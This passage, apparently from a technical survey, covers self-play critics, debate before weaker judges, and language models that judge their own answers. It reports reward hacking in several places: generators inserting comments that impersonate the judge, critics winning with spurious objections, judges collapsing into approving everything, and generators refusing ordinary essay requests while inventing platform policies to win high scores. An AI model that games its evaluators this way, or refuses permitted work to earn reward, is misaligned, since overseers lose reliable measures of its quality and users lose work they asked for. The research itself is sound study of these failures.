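When answers and verdicts share one group, verdicts get higher advantages simply because judging is easier. The advantages for answers add up to −1.4 and those for verdicts to +1.4. An equal shift for every answer to a question mainly adds noise, because it roughly cancels out over many updates, for the same reason that subtracting the score of an uncritiqued revision does. However, sharing a group systematically changes the weight of each role. The gap in advantage between right and wrong grows from 2.3 to 2.5 for answers and shrinks from 2.3 to 1.8 for verdicts.

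The measured effects are correspondingly small. Without separate normalisation, ICRL's average fell by 1.4 points. In PAG, separate normalisation made no difference by itself but added 0.8 points when the model also received the bonus for successful revisions.

Xu and colleagues separate answering from judging within a single text. The reward for a correct verdict on the final answer applies only to critique tokens, while the reward for a correct answer applies to every token. This keeps a good verdict from reinforcing a bad solution, but the two roles can still interfere, because updates from critique tokens also change the weights used to write the solution. The trained model was also a lenient judge, rejecting only 42.6 per cent of its wrong answers.

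Separate adapters would be a more thorough solution. Each role would have its own small set of trainable weights on top of a shared, frozen base model. At the size Batjargal and Tomuro used, a second adapter would add about 30 million parameters to a model of 3.1 billion, so most of the memory saving would remain. They consider separate adapters the most promising direction and know of no previous test of them for code. But separate adapters would stop anything learned in judging from directly improving the answers. When Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on critiques alone, the accuracy of its answers rose from 41.6 to 48.3 per cent.

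## Self-play in which critic and generator are opponents

When Yang and colleagues trained a model only on critiques of its own fresh answers, it seems to have learned to write wrong answers that were easy to judge. Reducing the generator's reward for every fault the critic finds removes the incentive to do this. The two roles then compete, like a chess program playing a copy of itself, whereas in the joint training described so far, both could gain from a better answer.

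### Two rewards with a fixed sum

Suppose the generator writes an answer *y* and the critic names one fault, *f*. Let *V(y,f)* be 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't. The rewards are

$$r_{\mathrm{critic}} = V(y,f), \qquad r_{\mathrm{generator}} = 1 - V(y,f).$$

The two players' rewards always add up to 1, so each can gain only at the other's expense. Subtracting ½ from both rewards makes the game strictly zero-sum without changing the incentives.

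If the critic claims that the list function from the introduction fails on [-4, -2], running the code confirms the claim, so the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. Once the generator fixes the function, the same objection earns nothing, so the critic has to look for another fault.

A third party has to confirm that a fault is real, because either player would always decide in its own favor. Checking one named fault is usually easier than searching for faults, but the third party must also decide what counts as a fault. For example, a crash on an empty list counts only if the task allows empty lists.

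### Planting errors for a critic to find

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this game to train a critic of mathematical reasoning. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step from a solution so that it contains a subtle error. The critic reads the solution up to that point and judges the latest step. Both models start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first learn their roles from examples based on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong.

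The game itself needs no further human labels. To confirm that a rewritten step contains an error, another model finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The pair enters the game only if at least 75 per cent of the attempts from the original step succeed and none from the rewritten step do. This check works like a diagnostic reward in reverse, since it measures how much a change harms the final answer.

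The rule excludes nearly all harmless rewrites. If a rewritten step left the solving model a 75 per cent chance of success, all eight attempts would fail only about once in 65,000 cases. But the rule also excludes real errors that the model sometimes notices and corrects, and a good critic should catch those too.

The critic earns +1 for detecting a confirmed error, and the sneaky generator gets −1. If the critic misses the error, the rewards reverse. The sneaky generator also loses when its rewrite does no harm. This penalty was essential. The share of rewrites that made the solving model fail rose from 21.5 to 33.6 per cent over the rounds with the penalty, compared with 12.1 per cent after one round without it. The researchers also show the critic correct steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

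Each score in the table is the average of the percentage of correct steps the critic accepts and the percentage of faulty steps it rejects. Guessing would score 50.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| After fine-tuning (round 0) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| After round 1 of the game | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| After round 2 of the game | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

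The game added 5 to 7 points to what fine-tuning had achieved. On DeltaBench, which includes very long chains of reasoning, all of that gain came from accepting more correct steps. The share of correct steps the critic accepted rose from 45.9 to 68.2 per cent, but the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0 to 52.8 per cent, even though it had been trained to catch planted errors.

Chen and colleagues also had the critic check each step while another model solved problems. If the critic rejected a step, the solving model had up to five new attempts at it. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 78.0 to 83.0 per cent. The solving model only had to write the step again, so the result is better evidence of the quality of the critic's verdicts than of its advice.

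### One objection for each answer

SPC's generator is useful only for training the critic. *RLAC* (2025) describes a game that trains a generator people would want to use, on tasks with too many requirements to check. A biography has to get every fact right, for example, and a program has to handle every possible input. If *F* is the set of possible faults, an answer is fully correct when

$$\min_{f \in F}\,\big[1 - V(y,f)\big] = 1.$$

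It's enough to check the fault that the answer is most likely to have, provided someone can find it. The critic *Q* takes on that search, and training solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; f\sim Q(\cdot|y)}\big[1 - V(y,f)\big],$$

which is the generator's reward in the game above. For each answer, the critic names one likely fault and a validator checks it. DPO then trains the generator to prefer answers that survived over those that didn't, and trains the critic to prefer faults that the validator confirmed.

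For biographies, the validator checks the disputed fact against Wikipedia. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences. FactScore is the share of facts that are correct.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
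| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that verifies every fact. The reduction ranged from 3.7 to 7.1 times across two model sizes and two biography lengths. These figures don't include the computation needed to run and train the critic.

For code, the critic proposes a test that it predicts the program will fail. A 7-billion-parameter coding model initially averaged 55.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks. It averaged 55.9 per cent after training with a full set of tests for each problem, and 56.6 per cent after training with RLAC instead. RLAC ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million, or 97.5 per cent fewer, but much of that reduction comes from using 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, it ran about 96 tests instead of 357, or 73 per cent fewer.

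The researchers also tried freezing the critic, using Qwen3-4B for the biographies. The generator's FactScore was slightly higher with the frozen critic (0.825 compared with 0.817), but it had learned to write less, and a generator can lower its risk of being caught in an error by making fewer claims. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 for the generator trained against a learning critic and 19.6 before training.

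By late in training, the frozen critic had also become little better than picking facts at random. The validator confirmed about 19 per cent of its objections, and about 18 per cent of the facts in its generator's test biographies were wrong. About 40 per cent of the learning critic's objections were correct, roughly twice the rate of random picking. It still missed many faults, so the generator often earned a full reward for a faulty answer.

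Similarly, on code, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent in three rounds, while a learning critic's share stayed above 39 per cent. The generator scored 93.3 per cent on HumanEval with the learning critic and 92.1 per cent with the frozen one, a difference of only two problems.

### Helpful and misleading critics

An opponent can also train a generator to resist bad advice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, call their version the Critic-Discernment Game. If the solver's first answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake. If it's right, a misleading critic invents one. The solver doesn't know which critic it faces and must decide whether to change its answer. With *R(y₀)* and *R(y₁)* as the grades before and after revision, the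 rewards simplify to

$$r_{\mathrm{helpful}} = \big(1-R(y_0)\big)R(y_1), \qquad r_{\mathrm{misleading}} = R(y_0)\big(1-R(y_1)\big), \qquad r_{\mathrm{solver}} = R(y_1) + \eta R(y_0),$$

where η is a bonus for being right the first time. The helpful critic therefore receives a diagnostic reward for repairs, and the misleading critic earns its reward by spoiling right answers. An answer key decides which critic takes part, so neither critic has to judge the answer. That task falls to the solver.

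In each of two rounds, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each role on its own successful outputs. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column is the change in accuracy when the model is asked to recheck its answer without a critic.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Detecting faulty steps (F1) | Change after rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 64.4 | +1.0 |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 50.8 | 67.4 | +0.8 |
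| Both critics | 51.7 | 71.4 | +1.4 |
| Misleading critic only | 50.9 | 69.7 | −3.0 |
| Helpful critic only | 51.1 | 68.9 | −0.5 |

The clearest gain is in detecting faulty steps. On ordinary problem-solving, the game did about as well as training the model to imitate its own correct answers, though imitation was slightly better on GSM8K and slightly worse on MATH-500. A solver trained against only one kind of critic may learn to obey or ignore all criticism, which would explain why rechecking made its answers worse. A solver facing both critics could also win by recognising their styles, since only the misleading critic comments on right answers, but that wouldn't explain its better error detection, because no critic took part in that test.

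### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In these three games, the third party's decision ultimately depends on an answer key, a test or an encyclopedia. In debate, a judge decides based on the arguments from both sides instead. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, hoping that a true claim would be easier to defend than a false one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early success at using a variant of DPO to train debaters on reading comprehension questions. The debaters argued for answers assigned to them.

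*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a generator that writes its own solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both generator and critic and learns from both roles. The judge is a weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The generator earns the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic earns 1 − *r*. The researchers use the answer key only to measure results.

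A frozen judge invites reward hacking, meaning that the generator learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues measure this as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (u - w)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here *u* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *w* the share of wrong answers it accepts, *a* the share of all answers that are right, and *q* the share of all answers it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If the generator learns to write so persuasively that the judge accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.29. The generator's reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92, although still only 70 of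 its 100 answers are right.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. The generator learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did later. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the generator's accuracy held near its peak.

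| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems, % |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 77.3 |

Debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The researchers estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. They consider the stable accuracy more important than the higher peak, because on tasks with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

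Some of the delay in hacking may come from slower learning rather than debate, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A run without a critic at the same low rate would show how much. In preliminary tests, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, which suggests that the critic has to learn along with the generator.

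The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. This made the judge easier to exploit, but letting the generator reply to the critique almost restored the accuracy of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The reply gave no advantage with the stronger judge.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests a limit on what the critic can contribute. The researchers froze the generator and trained the critic with the answer key in two ways. When they rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the frozen judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. The difference resembles the one between discriminability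 and helpfulness, except that here the critic must persuade a judge rather than guide a revision.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this reading. Without any training, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic tasks in three of five model pairings. It helped when the critic could classify answers better than the judge, and when the judge checked the critique's claims instead of summarising them.

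### Finding faults and mending them

A critic must do different things to earn an opponent's reward than to earn a diagnostic reward. The table compares the two, assuming the validator for the opponent's reward is reliable and the diagnostic reward equals the grade of the revised answer.

| Critique | Opponent's reward | Diagnostic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names a real fault, but the generator can't repair it | 1 | 0 |
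| Names a false fault in a wrong answer, which the generator repairs anyway | 0 | 1 |
| Raises a false alarm about a right answer, which the generator ignores | 0 | 1 |
| Approves a right answer | 0 | 1 |

When the critic is an opponent, its reward depends only on its diagnosis, which avoids much of the difficulty of deciding whether a critique caused an improvement. The critic also gains nothing by writing out the answer. But it has no reason to explain how to fix a fault, and neither RLAC nor the debate experiment includes a revision step, so neither shows whether the critiques help.

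The last two rows show another weakness. When the answer is right, a false alarm and an honest approval both earn nothing, so the critic never learns to approve. SPC avoids this by rewarding the critic for accepting correct steps. The problem is worse when the judge can make mistakes, because a false alarm sometimes succeeds. Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic by default to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding lost reward.

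### Uneven contests, trivial faults and cycling

Models learn little from self-play if one side nearly always wins. After SPC's first round, the sneaky generator fooled the newly trained critic only 13.2 per cent of the time, and training on these games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8 to 72.0. Chen and colleagues then matched the same generator against the earlier critic, which it fooled 32.5 per cent of the time, and training on those games produced the final score of 77.7.

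Balance between the opponents could matter because a comparison between the critic's critiques of an error requires some to succeed and others to fail. Suppose that the critic writes four critiques of each error, as in SPC's first round, and that all errors are equally hard to detect. If the critic has a 13.2 per cent chance of being fooled each time, its critiques would include both successes and failures for 43 per cent of errors. If that chance were 32.5 per cent, they would include both for 78 per cent of errors.

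In debate, the critic can win too easily by exploiting the judge. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default. They also describe another group's experiment, on easier problems, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The generator still became more accurate, so a critic that misleads the judge doesn't always ruin the generator's training.

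*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a worse outcome from a related game, in which one model splits a claim into smaller ones and another estimates how likely each is to be true. Training led to strategies that exploited the estimating model's weaknesses or provided no useful information. The models had only about 1 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

Critics can also raise trivial faults, which is a milder problem. Early in RLAC's training, the critic often named minor errors or objected to correct facts, and the generator's FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before it recovered. In the debate experiment, the critic learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. SPC screens out trivial faults by counting only errors that ruin the solution. RLAC's reward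 has no such filter and counts a wrong middle name as much as a wrong profession.

Players could also cycle between strategies. As the critic changes its target, a generator might learn to handle negative numbers but forget how to handle empty lists, then relearn empty lists and forget negative numbers. This is mostly conjecture so far. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling by matching each saved version of the generator against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training and the critic until about 25 per cent, with no clear sign of cycling after that. But the versions were only 5 per cent of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle. SPC and the Critic-Discernment Game both reuse data from earlier rounds, which should make forgetting less likely, but both ran for only two rounds,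 too few to reveal a cycle.

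## The case that a judge trained in the loop stops measuring quality

When the critic and generator are opponents, neither can raise its own reward by going easy on the other. But a single model that writes answers, scores them and learns from its own scores can increase the reward for both roles by scoring generously. Its scores could rise steadily while its answers stay the same or get worse.

### Two ways to raise a score

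Write *π_θ(y|x)* for the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer *y* to the question *x*, and *q_θ(x,y)* for the probability that the same model, acting as judge, approves that answer. If the model trains on its own approval, it maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, q_\theta(x,y).$$

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives a gradient with two parts:

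$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[q_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla q_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The first part makes answers with high scores more likely, and the second raises the scores of answers the model already gives. Only the first part can improve the answers, but both raise *J*, and the objective favours neither.

The second part may well be the easier way to raise *J*. Suppose the judge approves an answer with probability *q* = σ(*s* + *b*), where *s* is its assessment of that answer and *b* is its general readiness to approve. The derivative of *J* with respect to *b* is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which is positive unless the judge is certain about every answer. Raising *b* therefore increases the score on all questions at once, whereas writing better answers requires learning something about each kind of question.

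A judge that approves every answer can even produce a higher average score than a generator that gets every answer right. If 20 per cent of answers are right, and the judge approves 95 per cent of right answers and 65 per cent of wrong ones, the average score is 0.71. If the generator learned to get everything right and the judge stayed the same, the score would be 0.95. If the judge learned to approve everything and the generator stayed the same, the score would be 1, with 80 per cent of the answers still wrong.

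If a judge writes its verdict as text, the second part appears when the update reinforces the words "Yes, this is correct" because they produced a high score. Trainers can remove it by using a separate, frozen judge, so that *q* doesn't depend on θ. If the weights are shared, they can block the gradient by treating each score as a plain number and leaving the verdict out of the update. A third option is to train the judge towards known labels instead of higher scores, as Tango does. Blocking the gradient is less complete than freezing the judge, because training on the answers still changes the weights the judge uses, much as the extra lessons changed how Batjargal and Tomuro's model wrote code.

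None of this makes the first part safe. If *R* is the true grade of an answer and *e* = *q* − *R* is the judge's error, the first part splits again:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The last term pushes the generator towards answers that the judge overrates, whether or not the judge is frozen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from adaptation in which both sides change. It also notes that errors that are rare in the original model's answers can become common after optimisation.

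### A judge that approves everything

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, observed what appears to be the first kind of failure, over-approval. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points about Paris and don't use the word 'travel'". A different model had already split each instruction into a checklist. The model being trained wrote answers and judged them against each item, and the share of items it approved determined its reward. The researchers measured real progress on IFEval, 541 prompts whose requirements a simple program can check.

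Without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 updates while the model's own reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". They attribute it to the two routes to a higher score, and add that a model tends to be overconfident about the kind of answer it finds easiest to write.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the 19-point loss. If a judge approves every answer, all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal and the generator stops learning from them, so its score would plateau rather than fall. The damage probably happened earlier, while the judge still rejected some answers but for increasingly poor reasons, or came from changes in the model's judging that also affected its writing. The paper doesn't specify whether the updates in this run reinforced the verdicts directly, so we don't know how much the second part of the gradient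 contributed to the collapse.

Soft-SVeRL adds three safeguards:

- **Repeated votes:** the model judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- **Training as a judge:** it learns from examples with known labels, and from its own recent answers when its votes on them are clear enough to serve as labels.
- **A penalty for approval:** when an answer fails the checklist as a whole, training discourages the "yes" votes on its items.

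The rule for labelling recent answers leans towards rejection. An item gets a positive label if at least 75 per cent of the votes are "yes", and a negative label if at most 37.5 per cent are. With three votes, an item needs three "yes" votes to count as met, but counts as failed if it gets one or none.

The table compares these versions with training on other judges. All the other judges stayed fixed.

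| Source of the reward | Updates | IFEval, % |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.89 |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.77 |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.56 |
| Recent answers added | 100 | 76.27 |
| Eight votes instead of three | 100 | 77.02 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.83 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 200 | 82.41 |
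| Rule-based checks | 200 | 87.20 |

The safeguards turned a loss into a gain of about three points, but the evidence for them is weak. The collapse happened over 400 updates, while the runs with safeguards lasted only 100, so they don't show that the safeguards would prevent a collapse over 400. Each step from the weaker penalty onwards improves the result by roughly four prompts. The paper's discussion compares two strengths of penalty and finds that the weaker one did better, but it doesn't compare either with a run that had no penalty.

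The most useful comparison is with the frozen copy, which started with the same judgment as the unprotected model. Training on its judgments left accuracy almost unchanged, so a weak judge doesn't necessarily harm a generator, at least over 200 updates. The much larger gains with gpt-oss-20B suggest that the judge's accuracy matters more than any of the safeguards, and that a developer with access to a better judge has little reason to let this model judge itself.

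### An earlier account of the unstable loop

Researchers described a related problem before applying this kind of training to language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems in which a policy collects information and a second model, the discriminator, turns it into a reward. In one task, the policy moves a small window around a cluttered image, and the discriminator guesses which digit the image contains. The reward rises with the probability the discriminator gives to the correct digit.

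In this task the second part of the gradient is harmless because the score is the probability of a known label, and the discriminator should learn by raising that probability for the images already collected. The loop is still unstable because an untrained discriminator gives noisy rewards, which slow the policy's learning, and an untrained policy collects uninformative images, which slow the discriminator's learning. When Li and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed one that was already trained, the policy learned faster and reached a higher accuracy.

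Their remedy changes the reward. The usual choice is the logarithm of the discriminator's probability *q*, minus that of the label's starting probability *p₀*. A logarithm exaggerates errors when probabilities are small. If the right value is 0.10 and the discriminator gives 0.05 or 0.15 equally often, the errors in the logarithm are −0.69 and +0.41, which average −0.14, whereas the plain probabilities are right on average. Li and colleagues therefore use

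$$r = \max(q - p_0,\, 0).$$

This made learning faster and more stable in digit recognition, navigation and object counting with a simulated robot. The improvement was largest in the navigation task, where the discriminator chooses among 128 labels and the probabilities start out smallest. But the method assumes that a correct label exists, and it reduces noise rather than leniency. Li and colleagues left language models to future work.

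*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in a language model. When the discriminator gets only one update per generator update, it falls behind the generator, and its rewards become noisy and easy to exploit. The paper addresses this with extra discriminator updates, training data that includes older answers, and a limit on the size of each reward. The first two resemble the schedule Han and colleagues used to keep their critic ahead of its generator.

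### Wrong answers that look right

A judge's approval can stop indicating quality even when the judge doesn't become more lenient. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics questions from GSM8K and judge its own answers without seeing the answer key. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had approved over those it had rejected. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

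During training, the share of answers the judge approved on the 1,319 test questions rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. The figures after training are averages over three runs, which varied little.

DPO updated the model only on its answers, so the second part of the gradient was absent. To check whether the judge had changed anyway, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to score the answers the model gave before and after training to 128 sampled questions. The copy approved 65 per cent of the wrong answers from before training and 89 per cent of those from after. Since the copy was frozen, the increase came from the answers, which had become more convincing. They hadn't become longer, so added length doesn't explain the increase. The errors in the approved answers were in the arithmetic of otherwise tidy solutions.

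Zhou also ran the same training with the answer key in place of the judge. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the judge's approval hardly changed relative to accuracy. This indicates that the judge's rewards, not DPO, inflated its approval. It also shows that this amount of training could achieve little even with a perfect reward, so the flat accuracy under the judge's rewards is weaker evidence against the judge than the rise in approval.

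The errors also convinced judges that had not taken part in training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge approved in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8 | 55.2 |

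Llama was much harder to fool than the other two families, but requiring all three to agree barely improved on Llama alone. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have approved about 497 of the wrong answers, but they approved 581. Averaged over the three runs, the share of wrong answers that all three families approved rose from 43.6 to 65.1 per cent.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to approve them. So does any rule that combines the judges' votes, provided that an extra approval never turns its verdict into a rejection. Using the unanimous vote as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the three judges approved from 41 to 73 per cent. The share approved by a fourth judge, which had no part in the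 reward, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

The effect doesn't always appear. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no gain in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, probably because Llama was a strict judge from the start, approving only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers.

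### How large the gap can get

If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects, then the judge approves *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers. Subtracting the true accuracy *a* leaves the gap:

$$G = (1-a)f - am \le 1 - a.$$

A judge can overstate accuracy only by approving wrong answers, so the gap between judged and actual accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which is 1 − *a* when *a* is the accuracy. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it always holds if *a* is the current accuracy. It is a prediction that could fail only if *a* is the accuracy before training, because training could lower the accuracy and let the gap exceed 1 − *a*.

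In the main experiment the limit was 79.1 points and the measured gap was 73.5. When the same model could reason at length before answering, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 83.6 per cent, which set a limit of 16.4 points, and the gap was 8.6. The small gap is only partly reassuring, because the model gave fewer wrong answers for the judge to approve. The judge still approved 54 per cent of them after training, so its approval was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

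### Answering before judging

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, it still approved 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer first, and counted the proposed answer as approved only if the two matched. False approvals fell to 1.2 per cent, even though the judge could see the proposed answer throughout. A Llama judge improved similarly, approving 3.5 per cent of wrong answers under this rule.

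The 1.2 per cent comes from the sample of 128 questions and corresponds to about one wrong answer. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer, gives better evidence. In that version, the judge approved about 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of right ones on the full test set, both before and after training.

There is a reason to expect this. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. With *s* as the judge's accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong, this means

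$$f \le 1 - s.$$

Here *s* was about 0.93, so an independent judge should approve at most 7 per cent of wrong answers. When instructed to recompute, the judge approved them at ten times that rate, which suggests that its working followed the answer it was judging.

The same inequality shows why the remedy may work less well elsewhere. Zhou deliberately lowered the generator's accuracy by turning off its reasoning and making it reply in JSON, a structured data format. The judge was the same model, but it solved 93 per cent of the problems when it worked them out itself. In ordinary training the generator could reason too. The questions it still got wrong would be ones the judge also finds hard, so *s* would be lower and the two would be more likely to make the same mistake.

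Programming problems without the restrictive format show this limit. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and let a judge select one. This involves no training, but picking the judge's favourite from a larger set also favours answers that it overrates. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between its approval and the real pass rate grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the best of 16, while the pass rate of the selected programs rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Making the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

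Answering first also takes more computation. In the experiment with Gemma, the limit was 256 tokens for an ordinary verdict and 2,048 for the judge that solved the problem independently. For code, the limit was 24,576 tokens for the solution and another 12,288 for the verdict. The method needs answers that can be compared exactly, so it doesn't apply directly to a letter or a summary. When Zhou used the independent judge's verdicts as the training reward, false approvals stayed at zero, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

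### Judges that reason before scoring

The models in these experiments are small, and Zhou's training was short. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained generators for much longer, up to 1,200 updates, on general requests with no answer key. Their reference judge, the larger model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores, then kept these judges fixed and used their scores as the reward to train three generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO.

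Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. In the table, agreement measures how closely a judge's scores match the reference judge's, where 100 is perfect. The last column describes how the reference judge rated the generators as training went on.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
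| 8B, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what would happen in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but generators trained on the 14-billion-parameter judge eventually got almost perfect scores from it and declining scores from the reference judge. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

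Liu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 answers behind the reasoning judges' apparent success and found the same strategy in every one. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, for example, a trained Llama-3.1-8B refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade it. It then announced the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. The reference judge gave such answers high scores, and rewriting its instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

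The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares answers, this generator scored 89.6 per cent, above Google's far larger Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues show that the generator earned high ratings only when the small judges had copied the reference judge's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the small judges picked up the reference judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so both overrated the same answers.

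They also tried judges that compare two answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat, so the average reward was always the same and a generous judge couldn't raise it. The generators still found exploits. One learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 treated them as part of the user's request.

### What this means for diagnostic rewards

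If the trained judge also grades the revised answer, a critic can profit from both weaknesses. In the notation used for CTRL, where *z* is a question with its first answer, the expected score of the revision is the average of *q(y₁)* over critiques and revisions. When one model plays all the roles, the gradient has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(y_1)\nabla\log Q_\theta(c|z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[q(y_1)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1|z,c)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla q(y_1)\big].$$

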